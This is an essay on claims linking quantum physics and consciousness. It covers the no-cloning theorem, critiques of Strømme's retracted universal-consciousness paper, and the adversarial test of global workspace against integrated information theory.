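Nick Herbert designed a faster-than-light telegraph in 1981. In simplified form, Alice and Bob share an entangled pair of photons. If Alice measures hers along one axis, Bob's photon ends up as ↑ or ↓, and if she measures along another, it ends up as → or ←. Bob can't tell from a single photon which axis she chose. But if a laser could make a thousand copies of it, Bob could measure them all along the ↑↓ axis. They would all agree if Alice had chosen that axis and split about evenly if she had chosen the other.

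The mistake is in the copying. A device that copies ↑ and ↓ correctly turns ↑ into ↑↑ and ↓ into ↓↓. Because quantum evolution is linear, this settles what it does to →, which is (↑ + ↓)/√2:

what the device makes: (↑↑ + ↓↓)/√2

two real copies of →: (↑↑ + ↑↓ + ↓↑ + ↓↓)/2

The device makes an entangled pair instead of two copies, so Bob learns nothing. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, published this result, now known as the no-cloning theorem, in 1982. James Park had published a similar proof in 1970, but hardly anyone had noticed. The theorem helps explain why quantum cryptography is secure, since an eavesdropper can't copy the photons and send the originals on undisturbed. So the group's interest in telepathy helped physics, mainly because Herbert's proposal was precise enough for other physicists to find the error.

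### From Capra to Chopra

Books reached far more people than the seminar. Fritjof Capra, a member of the group, published *The Tao of Physics* in 1975, and Gary Zukav followed with *The Dancing Wu Li Masters* in 1979. Capra compared Buddhist ideas about the unity of all things with the "bootstrap" theory of the Berkeley physicist Geoffrey Chew, in which protons and similar particles are all made of one another and none is basic. Experiments were already leading physicists towards the view that protons are made of more basic particles, called quarks. If the bootstrap theory had been evidence for Buddhism, its failure should have counted against Buddhism. Capra wrote in the second edition that recent developments had invalidated nothing in the book.

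The 2004 film *What the Bleep Do We Know!?* went further and suggested that people can use thought to choose their reality. Its makers were students of J. Z. Knight, who says she channels a 35,000-year-old warrior called Ramtha. The philosopher David Albert, who had criticised Wigner's proposal as too vague, appears in the film as an expert. He later complained that he had spent hours explaining why quantum mechanics doesn't support the film's message, and that the editing made him seem to agree with it.

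Deepak Chopra, a physician, applied the vocabulary of quantum mechanics to medicine in *Quantum Healing* (1989) and later wrote that the mind causes ageing. When Richard Dawkins asked him about the physics in a 2007 documentary, Chopra said that he used "quantum" as a metaphor. But in 2012 he and Stuart Hameroff, the co-author of the Orch OR theory, proposed a literal "quantum soul". They suggested that when the heart stops, the quantum information in microtubules might continue to exist in the geometry of spacetime.

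Orch OR does not support this. Without the microtubules, no mass is in two places at once, so the energy E in the collapse time ħ/E is zero, and the collapse that would produce experience never happens.

### Two meanings of "observer"

Some of the appeal comes from vocabulary. In ordinary English an observer is a person who watches, but in quantum mechanics a single atom can be an observer. Readers who confuse the two meanings can easily take John Wheeler's phrase "participatory universe" to mean that the mind helps create the world. Wheeler did think that acts of observation help bring the world into being, but he counted any irreversible record as an observation, such as a click in a Geiger counter, and he insisted that consciousness has nothing to do with the quantum process.

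Maria Strømme, a professor of materials science at Uppsala University, nevertheless cites Wheeler in support of a theory in which consciousness produces space, time and matter. The Debrief's *New Study Claims “Universal Consciousness” Existed Before the Big Bang* reports that she also draws on the physicist David Bohm, and that in her theory consciousness links information, matter and the observer.

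### Two mysteries with one solution

David Chalmers joked that quantum theories of consciousness follow a "law of minimisation of mystery": consciousness is mysterious and quantum mechanics is mysterious, so perhaps the two mysteries have a common source. Few people apply the same reasoning to dark matter, which is also mysterious.

Two puzzles sometimes turn out to be one. In the early 1860s James Clerk Maxwell used electrical measurements by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch to calculate how fast a disturbance should travel through his model of electricity and magnetism. He got about 310,700 kilometres per second, within 1.4 per cent of the roughly 314,900 that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light. This agreement was a good reason to think that light is an electromagnetic wave. Nobody has used the mathematics of quantum measurement to calculate anything comparable about conscious experience.

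### "Not yet derived" and "not derivable"

In *Strømmes teori om medvetandet är värd att ta på allvar*, Brusewitz, Videgård and Parker (2026) defend Strømme by treating the lack of an explanation as evidence in itself, which they call "negative" evidence. They argue that decades of well-funded research haven't revealed how the brain produces consciousness, and that such a long failure normally means scientists are on the wrong track.

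Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 but did not explain it until 1957. Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg and Feynman all tried and failed in between. The eventual explanation used electrons, vibrating atoms and the ordinary Schrödinger equation. A long failure to explain a phenomenon can show that the problem is hard, or that researchers lack a concept, without showing that known laws are incomplete.

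Consciousness may be different because of the hard problem, but that is a philosophical argument about what physical descriptions can entail, and its strength doesn't depend on how long neuroscience has existed. Lövgren (2026), in *Nära döden-upplevelser ryms inom vanlig vetenskap*, also denies that the field has stalled, and points to three families of testable theories that took shape over the past twenty years. If decades without an agreed result count against neuroscience, more than a century without one should count against parapsychology, which Brusewitz and colleagues appeal to. They date its research on telepathy and precognition to the late nineteenth century.

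### Borrowed authority and impressive sentences

Uppsala University announced Strømme's theory in an interview with her, *Consciousness as the foundation* (2025). In it, she says that Einstein, Schrödinger, Heisenberg and Planck explored similar ideas, and that early quantum physicists reached them by scientific methods. Planck's newspaper remark fits her account, but Einstein's reply to Murphy was a flat rejection, and Schrödinger wrote his essay before his equation. In any case, a physicist's opinion about consciousness should be judged by the reasons for it.

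She also appeals to the Bible, the Koran and the Vedas. Lövgren (2026) answers in *Börja med människan, inte kosmos* that a belief can be common in many cultures without being true. The traditions also disagree, since some schools influenced by Buddhism deny that there is a self, and some deny consciousness itself.

Psychologists have measured how readily people find depth in empty sentences. For *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues took sentences from two websites that randomly combine fashionable words into grammatical sentences, one of them using words from Chopra's tweets. A typical result was "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." In the first of four studies, 280 Canadian students rated ten such sentences on a scale where 1 meant "not at all profound", 3 "fairly profound" and 5 "very profound". The average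 rating was 2.6, and about 27 per cent of the students gave an average above 3. Students who did better on tests of reflective thinking and vocabulary tended to give lower ratings.

Another of the studies added ten real tweets by Chopra. People who found the random sentences profound also tended to find the tweets profound, with a correlation of 0.88. In a further study, people gave low ratings to plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention," so they weren't simply rating everything highly. Craig Dalton objected in 2016 that a reader can find real meaning in a random sentence, much as people do in a Zen riddle. He may be right, but then the meaning comes from the reader, and the sentence isn't evidence about the universe.

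Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues (2019) found broadly similar links with reasoning and unfounded beliefs in Slovakia and Romania. These correlations don't show that any particular believer reasons badly.

Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. About 76 per cent rated the scientist's statements at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55 per cent for the guru's. A spiritual teacher may therefore gain more credibility by using the language of physics than a physicist would by using the language of religion.

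### What people hope for

Eddington welcomed quantum chance because it seemed to leave room for free will. But if the Born rule holds in brains, wanting something can't change the odds that a neuron fires. Schrödinger argued in 1951, despite his mysticism, that quantum chance couldn't be the basis of free choice.

Some of these claims offer hope of surviving death. In Strømme's theory, a person's consciousness returns to the universal field when the body dies. Brusewitz and colleagues cite near-death experiences as support. They say a person loses consciousness within 20 seconds of a cardiac arrest and the brain stops working within three to ten minutes, yet some patients later describe the room and the efforts to revive them. Lövgren replies that brain activity can continue near death.

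Sam Parnia and colleagues (2023) tried to test such reports by studying 567 cardiac arrests in hospitals. A tablet displayed images above the patient, and headphones played the names of three fruits. Of the 53 patients who survived, 28 were well enough for an interview. None reported the image. One named the fruits, which could be a lucky guess or a sign of some remaining hearing. The team also recorded nearly normal brain rhythms in some patients as late as an hour into resuscitation. Twenty-eight interviews are too few to rule out rare cases, but the recordings undermine the assumption that the brain must have been inactive.

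Others want the universe to have a moral purpose. Closer to Truth's *Strømme's Universal Consciousness as Foundational Field* argues that if all selves belong to one field, compassion is a metaphysical fact as well as an ideal. It isn't clear why that would follow, since we all live in the same electromagnetic field and nobody infers a duty to be kind from that.

### A field called consciousness

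Strømme's article, published in the physics journal *AIP Advances* in November 2025, starts from three "principles" taught by Sydney Banks, a Canadian New Age mystic: universal mind, universal consciousness and universal thought. In the article, universal consciousness is a formless field that existed before the Big Bang, and universal thought makes it collapse into space, time, matter and individual minds. forumNordic's *Universal Consciousness as a Foundational Field* outlines the mathematics, which comes from standard physics.

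| Mathematics | Usual meaning in physics | Meaning in Strømme's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition of states with amplitudes cₖ | Possible results of a measurement, with probabilities \|cₖ\|² | Possible forms of reality, including spacetime and individual awareness |
| Symmetry-breaking potential | How a uniform field settles into one of several states | How undivided consciousness takes on structure |
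| Quantum fluctuations | Small random variations in a field | The seeds of worlds and minds |
| Projection operator | The collapse rule for a measurement | Selection by universal thought |

The symmetry-breaking potential is the easiest to examine. In textbooks, a simple version for a field Φ is

V(Φ) = (λ/4)(Φ² − v²)²

The equation describes a hill at Φ = 0 with a valley on each side, at Φ = v and Φ = −v. A field balanced on the hilltop is symmetric between the two sides, but a small nudge sends it into one valley. "Consciousness" is only a name for Φ. If we called Φ "magnetisation" instead, the equation would stay the same, and it would describe something we can measure.

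A name is harmless if the theory also connects the field to other things. The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has a potential of this kind. Physicists obtain v, about 246 billion electronvolts, from the lifetime of a particle called the muon. The strength of the weak nuclear force is another measured number, about 0.65, and together they predict the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries that force:

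(0.65 × 246 billion) / 2 ≈ 80 billion electronvolts

Strømme's proposed consciousness field has no established link to electrons or neurons, and forumNordic lists the field's interactions with physical fields as a subject for future research.

The borrowed mathematics also loses its usual meaning without time. A field rolls off the peak of its potential over some interval, and its equation of motion gives the rate. Strømme describes the first collapse as "an atemporal creative act of mind", so it has no interval or rate. The probabilities |cₖ|² have a similar problem, because physicists check them by repeating a measurement many times, and nobody can repeat the origin of the universe.

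Strømme does propose tests. Focused intention might alter quantum fluctuations, the brain rhythms of two people meditating might become correlated, and wars or disasters might disturb random number generators around the world. The Debrief also mentions possible traces in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. None of these effects has a predicted size, which matters a great deal in practice. Suppose attention makes a generator produce ones with probability 0.5 + δ. To detect this at five standard errors, an experimenter needs about

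N = (2.5/δ)² random bits

Detecting an effect takes 625 million bits if δ = 0.0001 and more than six trillion if δ = 0.000001. If an experiment finds no effect, a supporter can still say that the effect is too small for that experiment to detect.

Choosing which data to count after an event is another way to protect a claim from being disproved. The Global Consciousness Project, which has run a network of random number generators since 1998, reported unusual results on 11 September 2001. Edwin May and James Spottiswoode reanalysed the data and found that the apparent effect depended on the chosen time window.

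Lövgren argues that if a failed test would refute Strømme's theory, the theory is already in doubt, because well-regarded journals have never reported the kind of effects it predicts. If a failed test wouldn't refute it, Lövgren sees little reason to take it seriously as science. The claim about journals is too strong, since *American Psychologist* published a favourable review of parapsychology by Etzel Cardeña, as Brusewitz and colleagues point out. But publication in a good journal doesn't show that the effects can be replicated in careful experiments.

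In 2011 Daryl Bem reported in a leading psychology journal that students could guess which of two curtains would hide an erotic picture, although a computer chose the position after the guess. They were right 53.1 per cent of the time. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a design that both believers and sceptics had helped to develop. In 37,836 trials the success rate was 49.89 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, so Bem's figure is roughly twelve standard errors higher.

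Lövgren's philosophical objection is more basic. Every experience we know has a definite character, such as the floral, cooling taste of Sichuan pepper. Strømme's universal consciousness is supposed to have none, and Lövgren can't see what remains of consciousness without one. Most panpsychists avoid this difficulty by attributing simple but definite experiences to small things and accepting that spacetime is real. Strømme's theory also barely addresses ordinary questions, such as whether we can be conscious of something without attending to it.

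Uppsala University had promoted the article, but Brenner and Zabzine (2025) soon distanced the physics department from it. Their *Statement* of 12 December also criticised how the university had handled the matter. *AIP Advances* later retracted the article. Uppsala University's *(Unpublished article) Consciousness as the foundation* (2025) carries a notice of the retraction dated 13 May 2026, and the university withdrew its interview six days later. The retraction means that the journal no longer vouches for the paper. It doesn't show that idealism is false, and the case against Strømme's physics doesn't depend on it.

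### In defence of strange motives

A spiritual motive doesn't make a claim false. Pauli wrote a long essay on Johannes Kepler, who placed the Sun at the centre of the planets partly because it reminded him of God the Father. In 1619 Kepler published a book about the musical harmony of the heavens. It contains the law that the square of a planet's period, in years, equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance. For Jupiter:

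11.86² ≈ 140.7 and 5.20³ ≈ 140.6

Astronomers kept the law and dropped the music, and an atheist can check the arithmetic as easily as Kepler could.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch recently defended idealism after an experience on a beach in which the boundary between himself and the world seemed to dissolve. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Wild New Paper Claims Human Brain Doesn't Produce Consciousness* that Koch says the most important task is to turn such insights into hypotheses that experiments can test, and that he doesn't offer the experience itself as evidence. Using a mystical experience as a source of hypotheses is reasonable, but the hypotheses still have to be developed and tested.

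Ridicule can also drive people away from questions that experiments could answer. John Clauser, who attended the Berkeley seminar, had run the first test of Bell's theorem with Stuart Freedman in 1972. Many physicists thought the subject was a waste of time, and Clauser never got a permanent professorship. He shared the Nobel Prize for this work in 2022.

Consciousness researchers had a similar quarrel in September 2023, when more than 100 of them signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Overgaard (2024) argues in *Bevidsthedsbomben* that explaining consciousness requires unconventional thinking. Integrated information theory has odd consequences, and its critics may be right that it is false. But it predicts which physical systems are conscious and to what degree, so critics can dispute those predictions without calling the theory pseudoscience.

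Herbert's telegraph received better treatment. One referee, GianCarlo Ghirardi, explained the error and recommended rejecting the paper. The other, Asher Peres, also knew it was wrong but recommended publishing it because he expected physicists to learn something from finding the mistake.

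## Testing theories of consciousness that add no new physics

Neuroscientists want theories of consciousness that are precise enough to be proved wrong, as Herbert's telegraph was, and most of their theories involve only ordinary neurons. A 2021 survey found 29 theories, according to The New York Times (2025), but they are hard to rule out. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, note that the theory a study will support can often be predicted from its methods alone, whatever the results. In 2018 a group of researchers set out to break this pattern by testing two of the best-known theories against each other.

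### Broadcasting to the whole brain

Bernard Baars proposed workspace theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others turned it into a theory about neurons. Your brain is always processing many things unconsciously, such as the pressure of your chair and the hum of a fridge. You become conscious of one of them when a network of neurons with long-distance connections takes in information about it, keeps that information active and makes it available for speech, memory and planning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place these neurons throughout the cortex but most densely in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal areas, and claim to explain "access consciousness", which means having information available for report, reasoning and control.

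The broadcast is supposed to start suddenly, in what the theory calls ignition. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, describes it as a phase transition, like water freezing. Simple arithmetic shows how a network can behave this way. Suppose 100 neurons are active, and each makes g others active one step later. After 20 steps the number is

100 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 if g = 0.9

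100 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 673 if g = 1.1

The activity either dies out or grows until something limits it. A slightly stronger stimulus or a little more attention could therefore decide whether a person sees a picture at all. Some evidence supports this. When two targets flash up in quick succession, people often miss the second, and they tend to see it either clearly or not at all.

### Starting from experience

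Integrated information theory, which Chalmers and McQueen used in their collapse model, works in the opposite direction, from experience to physical systems. Giulio Tononi starts with axioms, which are features he considers undeniable in every experience. For example, an experience is unified, and it is definite, with some contents and not others. He then asks what a physical system must be like to account for these features. To account for unity, he argues, the system must affect itself as a whole, and his Φ measures how far it does so.

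Take two units that are each on or off. In system A, each unit copies the other at every step. In system B, each unit copies itself. In both systems the present state reveals exactly which of four states came before, which is 2 bits of information. Now cut all connections between the units and look at what each one reveals about its own past. In an early version of the measure,

Φ(A) = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

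Φ(B) = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits

B is two separate systems, so under the theory it has no experience as a whole. To account for definiteness, Tononi adds that when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, because the calculation has to find the way of dividing the neurons in two that makes the least difference. Even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Tononi and his colleagues rely on anatomy instead, and expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex. Neurons there form dense, grid-like local networks, which should give a high Φ, while much of the prefrontal cortex seems to consist of more separate columns.

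### One face, two predictions

According to integrated information theory, an experience *is* the structure of causes and effects in the conscious network, so that network has to stay active as long as the experience lasts. If someone sees a face for 1.5 seconds and then a blank screen, activity at the back of the cortex should last about 1.5 seconds.

Workspace theory requires activity only when the contents of the workspace change. The prefrontal cortex should ignite 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears, then stop firing strongly while the information is stored without sustained activity. When the face disappears at 1.5 seconds, the person becomes aware of a blank screen, so there should be another burst 1.8 to 2.0 seconds after the face first appeared.

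Dehaene, Tononi and other supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on these predictions, what would count as failure, and what each result would mean. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, four months before the team announced its first results. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

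Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They tested 256 people: 120 in magnetic resonance scanners, 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Participants viewed faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw one of a few chosen targets. The pictures were large and clear, so neither side could attribute a failed prediction to a faint stimulus. For the scanner and magnetoencephalography data, the team used a third to settle its methods and tested the theories' predictions on the rest.

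### What failed

Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture came on, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

Integrated information theory passed its duration test, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity for as long as the picture was visible. But information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, even though the face was still visible and pointing the same way.

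The researchers also trained a computer to work out from brain activity what people were looking at. Using electrode data from the back of the cortex, it distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 70 per cent using prefrontal data (chance was 50). For the direction of a face, where chance was 33 per cent, its accuracy was about 95 per cent with data from the back of the cortex and no better than chance with data from the prefrontal electrodes. The magnetic recordings gave 35 per cent for the prefrontal cortex, and even that small excess over chance may have come from signals leaking in from other areas. These results are a problem for a theory in which the prefrontal cortex helps broadcast everything we are conscious of.

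Integrated information theory failed most directly in its prediction that early visual areas and the areas specialised for faces or objects would keep their fast electrical rhythms in step for the whole experience. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony, in slower rhythms, and the initial response to the picture explained most of it. Using the same agreed measure on the electrode recordings, they also failed to find the link that workspace theory predicted between those specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex. They did find that link, at about the predicted time, when they added a different measure as an exploratory analysis.

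### How each side answered

Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi replied that the results support their main claim, that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They blamed the missing synchrony on poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This complaint is reasonable, and more electrodes could settle it. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur in slower rhythms, but this new prediction needs new data.

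Dehaene pointed to the burst that did occur, even for pictures that had nothing to do with the task. He suggested that people saw each picture briefly, let their minds wander and never noticed it disappear. However, he had helped design the experiment, which assumed that they were conscious of each picture throughout. He proposed testing his explanation by making the disappearance interesting, for instance by having the object slide behind a screen. If people clearly notice that and there is still no second burst, his explanation will not account for its absence.

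A later defence, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, adds that the experiment used only visible pictures, so it couldn't test the theory's central claim about the difference between seen and unseen ones.

Dehaene also objected, with good reason, to counting lasting activity at the back of the cortex as a success for integrated information theory. Visual neurons respond to pictures even in anaesthetised animals, so almost any theory would expect that activity. Suppose integrated information theory makes the result 95 per cent likely, and a theory that regards the activity as unconscious makes it 90 per cent likely. Finding it then favours integrated information theory by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes this as a problem for the whole field, because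 when several theories predict the same brain signals, an experiment can challenge them without telling them apart.

Switching off brain areas would be more informative than recording from them. Integrated information theory predicts that a person without a working prefrontal cortex would still see faces, but they might be unable to tell anyone. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in monkeys and mice. Experimenters can intervene more directly in these animals, but the animals can't describe what they see either.

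### No new force, but a claim about what exists

Integrated information theory doesn't change any physical law. To calculate Φ, you start with a table of how each part of a system responds to the others. That table already gives the probabilities for what each part will do next, and a high Φ doesn't alter them.

Yet Tononi draws a conclusion that sounds like strong emergence. He holds that only systems with a maximum of Φ truly exist, in the sense of existing for themselves, and that only what truly exists can cause anything. In a 2022 essay on free will, he and his colleagues concluded that we, and not our neurons or atoms, are the true causes of what we do. This reverses Kim's worry that neurons would leave the mind with nothing to cause.

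Someone who thinks the neurons raised the woman's arm at the auction and someone who thinks only her conscious self did can use the same table to predict the same movement, so it is hard to see what observation could favor either view.

The theory makes the unusual prediction that a silent neuron contributes to an experience if it could have fired, but not if it was unable to. Disabling neurons that were already silent should therefore change what a person experiences. But if those neurons would have stayed silent anyway, disabling them changes nothing in the rest of the brain, including the parts that control speech, so the person would say exactly the same thing. If disabling them did change later firing, other theories could also explain a changed report.

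### The pseudoscience letter

When the team presented its first results in New York in June 2023, some journalists described integrated information theory as a leading or dominant theory. According to Forskning & Framsteg, several researchers were furious, and Hakwan Lau, who has developed a rival theory, began drafting a protest. On 15 September, 124 scholars posted the letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and that the theory should be called pseudoscience until it can be tested as a whole. They also objected to the theory's implication that plants might be slightly conscious, and worried that the theory would influence medical and ethical decisions.

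Integrated information theory has strange implications. In 2014 Scott Aaronson showed that a regular arrangement of simple logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call thinking, could have a higher Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and argued that even a plain two-dimensional grid could be conscious. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the theory, but the intuition that a grid can't be conscious is not experimental evidence.

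David Chalmers wrote that the theory had many problems but that calling it "pseudoscience" was like "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute" (post reproduced in Down To Earth's *Nobody knows how consciousness works but top researchers are fighting*). Critics of the letter also feared it would damage the reputation of consciousness research in general, according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023).

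The two sides argued again in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, where the critics set out their case at greater length. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues answered that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation. Their own theory, they said, starts from consciousness itself. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, examined the charge and looked for lessons for the field.

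Much of the dispute over integrated information theory comes from treating it as one claim. Its claims about the cortex are ordinary science, and one of them recently failed a test. But even if every experience is unified, as one of the theory's axioms states, it doesn't follow that the physical basis of experience must have a high Φ, and no brain recording could establish that inference. Tononi could drop the claim that consciousness depends on the back of the cortex and still keep both the axioms and Φ. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that workspace theorists could likewise assign their workspace to a different part of the brain. "Pseudoscience" is therefore too crude a word, but the critics are right that a successful prediction about the visual cortex lends almost no support to the theory's claims about plants or about what truly exists.

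### Have these theories earned their place?

Neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue in *Neuron* (October 2026) that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that the article's working title was blunter. Goodale and Owen complain that the theories are too flexible to fail, because supporters explain away bad results as problems of implementation and quietly change the predictions.

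Some researchers prefer experiments like one that Owen's team published in 2006. The team asked a woman in a vegetative state, awake but apparently unaware, to imagine playing tennis or walking round her home while she lay in a scanner. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did, which no grand theory of consciousness had predicted. Later studies found that some patients could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining these activities.

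The replies to the *Nature* study partly support this complaint, since neither side gave up anything central. But theories have been more useful than Goodale and Owen allow. Researchers sympathetic to integrated information theory reasoned that a conscious brain should have a widespread and varied response to a disturbance. They gave the brain a magnetic pulse, recorded its electrical response and measured how far a computer could compress the recording. The response is simple and compresses well in dreamless sleep and under propofol. It stays complex under ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive while they have vivid dreams. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, says this measure is moving towards clinical use. Unlike Owen's method, it doesn't require the patient to follow instructions. It isn't Φ, though, and doctors can use it without accepting the theory's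 axioms.

Another objection is that none of this addresses the hard problem. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that explaining when information becomes available for report doesn't directly explain why it feels like anything. Workspace theorists can reply that they set out to explain access. Tononi does try to explain feeling, by identifying an experience with a structure of causes and effects, but the *Nature* study didn't test that identity. Mckilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) suggests that consciousness might still seem mysterious even after scientists have a theory of it.

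The objection is sound, but theories with new physics face it too. Meanwhile, both of these theories made predictions that turned out to be wrong, which is more than most of their exotic competitors have managed. Four questions are useful for judging any such claim:

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| What variables does it use? | Activity in long-distance neurons, and which information is available for report and control | Φ and the structure of causes and effects; in practice, activity and synchrony at the back of the cortex |
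| What did it predict in advance? | Prefrontal bursts when a picture appears and disappears; only the first occurred | Activity that lasts as long as the picture, which occurred, and lasting synchrony, which did not |
| What would refute it? | People reliably reporting things that their brains never broadcast | For the claim about the cortex, loss of visual experience when only the prefrontal cortex stops working; for the axioms, no agreed test |
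| Does it change known laws? | No | No, but it adds a claim about which things truly exist |
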